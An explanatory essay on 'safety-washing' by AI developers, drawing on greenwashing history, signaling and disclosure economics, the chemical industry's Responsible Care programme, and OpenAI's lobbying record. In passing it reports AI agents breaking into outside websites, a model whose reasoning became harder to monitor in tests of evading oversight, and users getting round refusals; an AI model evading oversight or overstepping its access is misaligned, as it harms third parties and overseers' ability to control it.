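# Safety-washing in AI: why developers overstate safety, and how to tell a claim from demonstrated safety

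## What safety-washing means

Safety-washing is misleading people into thinking that an AI system is safer, or that its developer does more for safety, than the facts support. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the older word for companies' exaggerated environmental claims. A developer can safety-wash without lying, by making a true but misleading statement, heavily advertising a committee, or using a test that its model was bound to pass. The opposite is demonstrated safety, which means a specific claim backed by evidence that outsiders can check and that could have come out against the developer.

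Several terms recur in these claims. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. An aligned system is not automatically safe, since some users intend harm. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies report on themselves in system cards, safety frameworks and voluntary commitments. A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its capabilities, risks and safety tests. A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. As The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out, each company writes,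 grades and can revise its own framework. A *voluntary commitment* is a public pledge that no law requires and no authority can enforce as such.

### From hotel towels to AI

In 1986 the biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" to describe hotel notices that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. The notices did not mention that this also cut the hotels' laundry bills (Seele and Schultz, 2022, *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*). Oil companies and other polluters were already greenwashing in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when they ran huge advertising campaigns that presented them as environmentally friendly.

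The technology version, "ethics washing", appeared in 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the phrase to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner complained that governments and companies had begun to treat ethics as the easy alternative to regulation. He describes a panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for DeepMind receiving the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner still saw a role for ethics, and listed minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the framework and the law conflict.

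The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, made the stronger charge that companies take part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent laws, as AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports. Yet the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints an extract in which he called the group's guidelines the best in the world on their subject, while admitting he was not proud of them. So he thought a text could be partly cover for industry and still worth having. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned of the opposite fault, in which critics become so used to the charge that they dismiss ethics altogether.

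The term "machinewashing" came from *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, a 2018 Boston Globe essay by Obradovich, Powers and colleagues. They pointed to Google's seven AI principles, a Microsoft book on human-centred AI and an ethics panel at the software company SAP that included a theologian. Some of the industry's publicity, they wrote, created "the surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality". They claimed only that outsiders had no way to tell whether the principles were empty.

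Seele and Schultz later turned the idea into a model. In it, unsettled regulation and pressure from activists and the press create conditions in which a company may mislead. Its motives are to gain reputation, legitimacy and a competitive edge, and to keep control of its algorithms and data. It may mislead with words or images, by leaving things out, by lobbying, or through symbolic acts such as setting up an ethics board that depends on management for funding. If this works, the company gains an ethical image and perhaps avoids stricter rules. Seele and Schultz also argue that AI is harder to police than pollution, because few people can see inside an algorithm, while anyone can see an oil spill, and because a software update can change a product after its critics have examined it.

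Adam Scholl popularized the term "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing* (2022), a two-minute post on the forum LessWrong. It opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. Scholl wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. He had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but he took the figures from a book hostile to the company and said he would not be stunned if they were misleading. He argued that as alignment research attracts more money and attention, more people gain from making their projects look like alignment research. His example was a company that planned to train AI models to use every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do harm, but admitted that he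 knew only what was on its website.

Scholl may not have been the first to use the term. A commenter under his post remembered people in AI ethics using it often in 2018. In January 2023, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, another discussion site, made a very similar point, and its author noticed Scholl's post only after writing a draft. The forum post focused more on companies than on research projects. It defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for its maker. For example, a company might show off its safety team to journalists while giving the team little power.

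### A broad sense, a narrow sense and a neighbour

In machine-learning research, the word has a narrower sense. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use it to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, a risk they examined statistically across dozens of models. Capability and safety in AI are harder to tell apart than speed and security in ordinary computing. A more capable model makes fewer random mistakes, which is a kind of safety, but it can also do more damage in malicious hands. A developer that has only trained a larger model may therefore see several "safety" scores go up and announce progress on safety that it did nothing specific to achieve.

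The senses also differ in whether they imply blame. Seele and Schultz treat machinewashing as a deliberate strategy. Ren and colleagues also include work that people misconstrue as safety research, and researchers can sincerely misconstrue their own work this way.

The broad sense of the term is still expanding. *Yapay zekâ*, a September 2026 column in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim, applies "safety-washing" to warnings of danger. It criticises Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower progress at the frontier while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The columnist argues that admitting the danger becomes a licence to go on producing it. A warning is not a claim that the product is safe, so the term fits only where the warning leads people to overestimate what the company is doing about the danger. The columnist sensibly judges the company by how much growth,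 speed and profit it will give up.

AI washing differs from safety-washing. It means overstating how much AI a product contains or what the AI can do. Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) already described companies that misrepresented how much of their service was automated. The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing* adds the relabelling of old statistical models and spreadsheets as AI, and a newer habit of blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. A firm is safety-washing when it sells a powerful model as harmless on thin evidence. Regulators have had more practice with AI washing, but the same marketing material can do both.

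### How wide "safety" has become

The word "safety" is part of the trouble. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the engineering definition, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Safety in this sense always depends on the setting in which people use the system. It also requires a judgement about which risks are acceptable, because nobody can remove all risk.

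Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of safety in AI has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of words to do with harm. One of Haslam's examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word later spread sideways to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and downwards to milder ones, such as unintended or one-off acts. Fearnley and Habli find that safety in AI has spread sideways to include discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction, and downwards to include anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots. After the British government's AI summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

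Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether this is progress. Using "safety" more broadly draws attention to neglected harms. It can also force developers to be more precise, for instance in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. But a press release doesn't have to be that precise. Suppose a developer calls a new model "our safest yet". Nobody could check the claim, because it might refer to fewer insults, less biased hiring advice, firmer refusals to discuss weapons or better behaviour when nobody is watching. A reader who worries about weapons will probably take it as a statement about weapons, even though the developer has said nothing false.

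Even a more specific word can be used to describe a mixed result. OpenAI described its GPT-6 Astra model as its best-aligned so far, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. On one internal test of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for an earlier model to 3.4%. OpenAI also said that in tests of the model's ability to evade oversight, its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Someone who saw only the first finding would be too confident. But OpenAI disclosed the second finding itself, which counts against a charge of safety-washing.

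Developers can substitute one meaning of safety for another in either direction. A common complaint is that companies answer questions about catastrophe with filters against rude language. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes the reverse complaint to the Associated Press in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing dangers such as military uses of AI. Neither set of priorities is safety-washing in itself. A team that finds extinction far-fetched and works on medical misdiagnosis is making AI safer, and calling its work safety-washing would turn the term into a way to attack rival research programmes. A developer misleads people when it lets them mistake evidence about one harm for evidence about another.

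### Four cases that the word blurs

Since the word accuses somebody, it matters which conduct it covers. Imagine a developer called Larkfield.

The plainest kind of safety-washing is a false statement, which could equally be called a lie. Suppose Larkfield announces that an independent laboratory has tested whether its new model can help people make dangerous viruses, when no laboratory has done so.

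A true claim can also be safety-washing if it misleads. Larkfield announces that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests, and the figure is correct. Its testers asked each question once, bluntly, in English. They also found that the model answered half the time when they reworded a question, but the company left that out. The term "safety-washing" is especially useful for claims like this, which are misleading but not false.

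Larkfield pledges to give outside testers sixty days with every model before release. It intends to keep the pledge, and does so twice. Then a rival launches early, and Larkfield publicly abandons the pledge. People may fairly call the company unreliable, but it did not mislead anyone about its intentions when it made the promise. It would be misleading people if its managers never expected to keep the promise, or if its sales team kept quoting it after the company dropped it.

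**An honest error.** Larkfield reports that its monitoring software catches 95% of the model's attempts to get around its restrictions, and publishes its method. An outside researcher finds a bug in the scoring, and the true figure turns out to be 70%. Larkfield corrects the number within a week. This is not safety-washing, but it would be if Larkfield still printed 95% in next year's brochure.

These cases differ in what the company knew and when. Outsiders can rarely see that, so the broken promise looks the same to them whether or not anyone meant it. The person who writes an announcement may also never have met the person who ran the test. Motives can be mixed, too. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held", and in the same interview described the commercial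 pressure behind them. Scholl said much the same of hotels, where some of the towel signs are surely the work of people who care.

Judging the claim is therefore more practical than judging the motive. One can ask what the developer led people to believe, whether it had information that showed otherwise, and whether it corrected the claim once it knew. Answering these questions doesn't require knowing anyone's motive, although the second often requires documents that only the company has.

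### Who the claims are for

Developers make safety claims to four main audiences and want something different from each.

Developers want lawmakers to lighten rules, delay them, or let developers help write them. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the leading companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. The two claims are compatible, because a company may want regulation and also prefer the version it drafted.

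AI developers want money from investors and customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares that autumn, while cheaper models that anyone can download were catching up. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla report that put the gap in capability at just over four months. When a rival's product is nearly as good and costs less, a reputation for safety is one of the few reasons left to pay more.

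Some job candidates with scarce skills also have ethical concerns about the work. In the comments under his post, Scholl worried that people often conclude that building more capable AI must somehow help with safety, just because an organisation's leaders pay lip service to it. A developer that can persuade a worried engineer of this gains the engineer's labour and occupies someone who might otherwise criticise it.

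The public matters most to a developer after something has gone wrong. The developer then wants people to keep using the product, accept that the problem is under control and not demand that somebody else take charge of it. After a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside websites, the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

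## Economic theory of why companies overstate safety

Lawmakers, customers, job candidates and the public cannot observe safety directly. A customer who tries a chatbot for an afternoon learns how fast it is and whether its answers are useful, but not how often it would help someone determined to poison people or how it will behave after the next update. The developer knows more, though often less than it would like.

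Economists say a product has hidden quality when buyers can't tell how good it is. The best-known consequence is the "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer only an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. By the same logic, a developer that spends heavily on safety can't charge extra for it if customers can't distinguish it from a developer that spends nothing and can make the same claims.

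### Words that cost nothing

A claim of safety may be *cheap talk*, which *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines as plain conversation that binds nobody and has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, so a speaker loses nothing directly by lying. Such talk can still be informative. A hiker can believe a mountain guide about the safest path because the guide wants to get down alive too. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) explain that a speaker and a listener with the same interests can reach an outcome in which the speaker reveals everything. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the listener does no better than by ignoring the speaker, an outcome game theorists call "babbling".

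Most companies and customers have interests that only partly align. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. They found that the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval the truth is in.

Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Customers want to know the number, and the developer wants them to believe a figure 0.1 higher. Each side loses more the further the customers' belief is from the figure that side wants. Customers can't trust a precise report, because the developer would inflate it, but they can trust a vague one. The developer reports "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it, and customers take these to mean 0.15 and 0.65, the middle of each interval. At exactly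 0.3 the developer wants customers to believe 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If it wanted to inflate their belief by 0.25 or more, customers couldn't trust even a vague report and would learn nothing.

A developer might want customers to trust it only slightly more than they should if overconfident customers would sue. But when a lawmaker is deciding whether to regulate it, the developer will usually want to look as safe as possible, whatever the truth. Every developer then picks the strongest phrase available, so the lawmaker learns nothing from it.

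Listeners in these economic models know the speaker's motives and discount the claim accordingly, so it is unclear why a company would exaggerate. One explanation is that some real listeners take claims at face value. Another is that once every rival calls its AI model safe, a company that doesn't will look as if it has something to hide.

### Acts that an unsafe company cannot afford

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gave the classic account of how hidden quality can be revealed. An employer can see an applicant's education but not their ability. If able people find a degree easier to get, the degree can distinguish them even if they learned nothing useful. LSE's teaching notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) state that the cost of the signal has to fall as the quality of the sender rises. An act that meets this condition is called a *costly signal*.

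A signal separates a safe company from an unsafe one only if it costs the safe company less than being believed is worth, and costs the unsafe company more. Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary developer, has a safe model this time and its rival Dunmore does not. Being believed safe is worth 10 to either company. A public pledge costs either of them 1, so both make one and come out 9 ahead, and nobody can tell them apart. Admitting an outside evaluator who is free to publish costs Larkfield 2 and Dunmore 15. Larkfield gains 8 by doing it, but Dunmore would lose 5 and refuses, so customers can tell which company is safe.

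The difference between 2 and 15 depends on the terms of the visit. Suppose hosting the evaluator costs either company 2 in staff time. The evaluator has a 65% chance of finding Dunmore's problem, and publication would cost Dunmore 20, so the expected loss of 13 brings its total to 15. If the evaluator has only a weekend and the chance drops below 40%, Dunmore's total falls below 10 and it will host the evaluator too. If the contract lets the company block publication, the visit costs each company 2 and proves nothing, but either company can publicize it just as effectively.

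An expense doesn't signal safety if an unsafe company would pay it too. A donation of 8 to a safety institute would cost both companies the same, and both would pay it to gain 10. Refusing an evaluation doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, either. If Larkfield had trade secrets that an evaluator might leak, the visit could cost it 12, more than the 10 it would gain, and it would refuse despite having a safe model.

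### Forestalling a law

A company may have good reason to make a real improvement when its audience is a lawmaker. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) applies models of how established firms keep rivals out of a market to politics. The "entrant" is a group of consumers who want a law and must spend resources to enter politics. A firm tries to deter a commercial rival by making entry unprofitable, but it can deter these consumers by making them better off, restraining itself just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble.

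Suppose a law would be worth 50 to its supporters, and a successful campaign for it would cost them 30. They would gain 20, so they campaign. Now suppose the companies first announce voluntary measures that the supporters believe are worth 25. The law would then add only another 25, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so they don't campaign.

If the measures are worth 25, the supporters get 25 without campaigning, where a campaign would have left them with 20. But if the measures are worth only 5, the law would have added 45 and a campaign would have been worthwhile, so the supporters end up with 5 when they could have had 20.

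The companies don't have to offer measures as good as the law. In this example, the supporters need to value the measures at just over 20, and the more a campaign costs, the less the companies have to offer. If the supporters can't check the measures, the companies can offer less and exaggerate what the measures do.

That last step goes beyond what Maxwell and colleagues showed. Their model and evidence are both about real restraint. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals as the threat grew. So pre-emption can reduce pollution, at least for a time. The measure is indirect, however, since a growing conservation movement could put pressure on firms in other ways. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other motives for voluntary cuts, including avoiding boycotts and future liability,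 attracting fewer inspections, and encouraging stricter standards that will cost rivals more.

A weak voluntary scheme may also be the result of a law's failure rather than its cause. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied schemes in which a government gives modest technical help and good publicity to firms that reach environmental goals. Lyon showed that governments may turn to these weak tools when political opposition has already made a tax impossible, whereas earlier theorists had treated them as a cheap way to pre-empt regulation. Since an observer sees a voluntary scheme and no law in both cases, telling them apart requires knowing whether the law had a real chance before the companies made their offer, and whether the offer changed anyone's mind, which researchers can test by experiment.

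### Telling half the truth

Documents, test results and inspectors often limit what companies can claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of situations with cheap talk at one end. At the other end, outsiders can verify whatever a company discloses, so it can withhold facts but not lie about them.

In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) used this second assumption to build what they believed was the first economic model of greenwashing. They define greenwash as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad, to create an overly favourable image. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which advertised its advanced wastewater treatment. An activist report found the equipment on 3 of its 26 ships, those that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. In another example, American electric utilities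 could choose to report greenhouse gas cuts to the government project by project. Between 1995 and 2003, utilities that joined the scheme reported reductions while their total emissions rose, whereas emissions fell at the utilities that stayed out.

Earlier theorists had shown that if people assumed the worst about whatever was missing, companies would have to disclose everything. Lyon and Maxwell argue that people don't assume the worst because they don't know what the company knows. A missing result may mean that a test went badly or that nobody ran it.

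With some invented numbers, their model works as follows. A passed safety test adds 10 to a company's market value and a failed one adds nothing. Investors expect Larkfield to pass 80% of its tests and Dunmore to pass 40%, and they think each company has an even chance of knowing any particular result. In fact each company has learned that it passed one test and failed another. If nobody punishes half-disclosure, investors will value the two tests like this:

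| | Publishes only the pass | Publishes both | Publishes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield (good reputation) | 16.7 | 10 | 13.3 |
| Dunmore (poor reputation) | 12.5 | 10 | 5 |

Both companies do best by publishing only the pass. That can change if an activist audits companies that report only good news and runs a damaging campaign against any found hiding a failure. The activist doesn't punish companies for reporting bad results or for publishing nothing. If publishing only the pass carries an expected loss of 10, it becomes the worst choice for both companies. Dunmore then publishes both results, because its pass is a pleasant surprise and investors had more or less assumed the failure. Larkfield publishes nothing, because investors already expect it to pass, so it would gain little by reporting the pass and lose a lot by reporting the failure.

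Lyon and Maxwell prove that penalties for greenwashing reduce it, but the penalties may not give the public more information. Companies with poor reputations and good internal information tend to disclose more, while those with good reputations and patchy information tend to stop disclosing, so the public loses even the partial information it had. Lyon and Maxwell mention that BP advertised its work on global warming and was denounced for it at a summit in Johannesburg, while Exxon, a vocal sceptic about climate change, attracted less attention from activists.

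Better internal measurement can lead a company to disclose more. Suppose investors know that Larkfield has a testing system that gives it a 90% chance of knowing any result. They will read its silence as bad news, which makes silence worth only about 6, so Larkfield publishes both results. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments have a reason to push companies to monitor themselves, even if monitoring does nothing for the environment directly. In their model, companies won't do this voluntarily, because a manager with a failure to hide is better off if outsiders think he might not know about it.

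Some evidence fits the model. A study of major oil companies found that on average they doubled the space their annual reports gave to the environment after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Lyon and Maxwell interpret this as dirty companies becoming more open under scrutiny. But the companies could have written more without being more candid, and Exxon practically had to describe the spill to its shareholders. The model is also narrow, because its activist follows a fixed rule and its companies can change what they publish but not how they perform.

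### What pushes a company to greenwash

*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it. It classifies companies as "green" or "brown" by their performance and "vocal" or "silent" by their communication, so a company that greenwashes is both brown and vocal. A company can start greenwashing by promoting a poor record, or by letting its performance decline while it keeps advertising a good one. The second route matters for AI because a claim that was true of last year's model may stay on the developer's website after the model has changed.

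Demand for green products, investors' interest in green firms and competition all push companies to make environmental claims. Delmas and Burbano put most weight on weak and uncertain regulation, because it lets companies exaggerate with little risk of punishment. By their count, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. In one of these, it accused the retailer Kmart of falsely calling disposable plates biodegradable. The plates may have broken down in compost, but most customers' rubbish went to landfills or incinerators, where they wouldn't. Delmas and Burbano note that even a vegetable might not count as biodegradable by that standard. Whether an AI system is safe similarly depends on the setting in which it is used.

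Size can also make the risk easier for a company to take. A Columbia Business School article on the Volkswagen emissions scandal quotes Burbano and Delmas's view that larger, more profitable firms can better withstand the fines, lawsuits and damaged reputation that follow if they get caught.

Some of the causes Delmas and Burbano list involve no plan to deceive. The marketing department may not talk to the engineers, or its bonuses may depend on sales alone. Managers may be too optimistic, may look at one decision in isolation, or may care much more about this quarter than about a scandal in five years. These explanations fit safety claims too. Delmas and Burbano favoured stricter enforcement in principle but, like Lyon and Maxwell, worried that it might also discourage companies from making useful claims.

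### What Responsible Care achieved

The chemical industry is the best test of what happens when companies promise to regulate themselves and nobody enforces the promise. Its reputation collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied self-regulatory codes, observes that trade associations adopt them in industries that the public thinks are unsafe or untrustworthy.

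In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices without setting targets for results. One, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying how much. Companies graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one for that reason when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

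King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. American law requires factories above a certain size to report how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each was, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. To measure how well known the firms were, they asked business students which names and brands they recognised.

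The programme's members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more for their size and type of business, as one would expect if membership helped poor performers hide their records. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the firms with the most to hide. A related problem is moral hazard, in which firms join and then don't do what the scheme requires.

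After 1990, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their part of the industry. The gap was statistically significant in the simpler analysis. It remained when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, but was no longer significant. They were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care made its members worse, and more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

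The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by roughly 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rate rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critical attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, and so appeared to pollute more at the start. King and Lenox's models explained only a small part of why some firms improved and others didn't. They also measured toxic releases, not accidents or worker safety, where members might have done better.

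For comparison, King and Lenox looked at nuclear power, where American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police themselves. A scholar who studied the institute judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice shared its assessment of a member with the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who are informed enough to know when to impose them.

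Responsible Care later changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme that third parties would verify. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that, according to a federal report, his research had helped the programme achieve its promise. So the study counts against the early, unenforced version of the scheme, but it doesn't show that voluntary schemes can't work.

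### From chemicals to AI

AI developers share a reputation, much as chemical companies do, and an accident at one could lead to regulation of all of them. This gives careful developers a reason to promote common standards and careless ones a reason to sign up to them. Developers also write and grade their own safety frameworks, which can require tests and committees without setting a limit on the remaining risk.

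Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power than to chemicals in that only a handful of companies are involved, which should make it easier for them to monitor one another. But AI developers compete fiercely, and they have no regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to step in when one of them ignores the others' criticism.

A bigger difference is that safety is harder to measure in AI. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because members and non-members had to report the same quantities every year, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody publishes a comparable annual figure for AI models, and it isn't clear what the figure would count. A pound of arsenic is equally poisonous whichever factory releases it, but a trick for getting around a model's restrictions matters more if the model is more capable. The disasters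 that worry people most also haven't happened yet, so a record of past harm would be weak evidence about them.

Lyon and Maxwell's model fits AI better here, because it is about what outsiders think a company knows. If Larkfield has to run a fixed list of tests on every model, people can draw conclusions from any result it leaves out. But if it chooses its own tests, they can't tell whether it hid a failure or never ran the test, and punishing it for an incomplete system card may only lead it to publish a shorter one.

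Customers also give AI developers a stronger reason to be safe than they give chemical companies. People who buy an AI model will notice if it ignores their instructions or deletes their files, whereas people who buy solvent rarely notice the factory's pollution. A developer that exaggerates its model's safety in these respects will soon have angry customers. Customers have less reason to notice or care when the harm falls on strangers, such as when someone else uses the same model to plan an attack, so a developer has the most to gain by overstating its model's safety against that kind of harm.

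## The public record on regulation: pledges and lobbying

One way to check a developer's promises to the public is to compare them with what it asks of lawmakers. Companies write to governors, propose amendments and take sides on bills, and much of this eventually becomes public.

A simple way to test a company's pledge is to check whether the company supports making it enforceable. Suppose an AI developer promises to let outside experts test every model before release. If it means to keep the promise, a law requiring the same tests will add little to its work and will stop competitors from getting ahead by skipping them. If the developer lobbies against the law, that is a reason to doubt the promise. It is a weaker reason if the law demands much more than the developer promised, or if the developer is backing a better law instead.

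### Washington and Brussels, 2022 to 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside an IBM executive and the academic Gary Marcus (Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Altman called for binding rules, including a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could take a licence away. He told Senator Kennedy that the rules should also require a model to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether it can copy itself, and require independent experts to audit the results (Hygonews).

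Five weeks later, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission, showing that OpenAI had tried to soften the EU's draft AI Act. The argument was mostly about which systems the law would class as "high risk", which brings requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a seven-page paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

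OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It argued that a labelling rule elsewhere in the Act was enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description. It also asked for permission to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment. That last change could have made people safer.

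The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. That version put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties, a change OpenAI said it had supported. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much effect OpenAI's paper had.

Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now, who read the paper for TIME, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safeguards, but said no when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum.

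The dates weaken the charge of hypocrisy. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's testimony and about two months before it released ChatGPT. The company told TIME that the draft law had changed a lot since then. Altman also wanted licences for the most powerful systems, and someone could consistently want to license those and leave GPT-3 alone. But in the paper, OpenAI objected to a rule that might cover all of its general-purpose systems by default. In the same month that he asked the Senate for licences, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He later said it had no plans to leave.

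OpenAI also used claims about its own safety to lobby. In the paper it called its approach to reducing risk "industry-leading", and appeared to suggest that this was enough reason not to class its systems as high risk. In March 2023 its staff demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials and told them that instructions could make the system refuse to explain, for example, how to create dangerous substances. This was true, but as Perrigo points out, researchers had shown that users could get around such refusals. Officials needed both facts to judge whether the safeguard could replace a legal duty.

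### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to publish reports on what the systems could and could not do. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

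Altman's proposal to the Senate two months earlier had been much stronger than these pledges. The companies promised to run tests, but not to hold back a model that failed, and no agency could withdraw a licence. The lack of licensing wasn't necessarily the companies' doing, since a president can't set up a licensing system without Congress. The administration presented the pledges as temporary. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action", and an executive order on AI followed in October.

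Five days after the July announcement, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would form a trade organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as perhaps the first true AI lobby, formed to help shape new rules. Companies would have done this whether they sincerely wanted good rules or wanted weak ones, and their aims would become clear only when a legislature had a bill to vote on.

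### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required frontier developers to write safety and security protocols against critical harms such as chemical and biological attacks, and the state's attorney general would have enforced them.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In its letter of 21 August, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said that the company supported the bill's focus on safety but that the federal government should regulate frontier models. He argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand them. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. The bill had also drawn criticism from outside the industry, including from Nancy Pelosi and other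 Californian members of Congress.

Kwon then listed what the federal government was already doing about AI risks, including the voluntary commitments of July 2023. So OpenAI used an unenforceable pledge as an argument against a binding state law. This is close to the pre-emption that Maxwell and colleagues modelled, in which voluntary measures make a law seem less necessary. Kwon also wrote that the commitments had "reinforced our existing practices", which suggests that OpenAI changed little to meet them.

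OpenAI could still have passed the test by supporting a binding federal law. Kwon named three federal bills that it backed, but as he described them, none put a duty on developers. He said one would give Congress's support to the US AI Safety Institute (a government testing body), another would widen access to research resources, and the third would improve AI education.

A company may sincerely prefer federal law to state law, because a model is the same product in every state and states may lack access to the secret information needed to test it for weapons risks. But while Congress passes nothing, a company that wants only federal rules will oppose the same state bills as a company that wants no rules. A company can show that it wants federal rules by backing a federal bill that would bind it.

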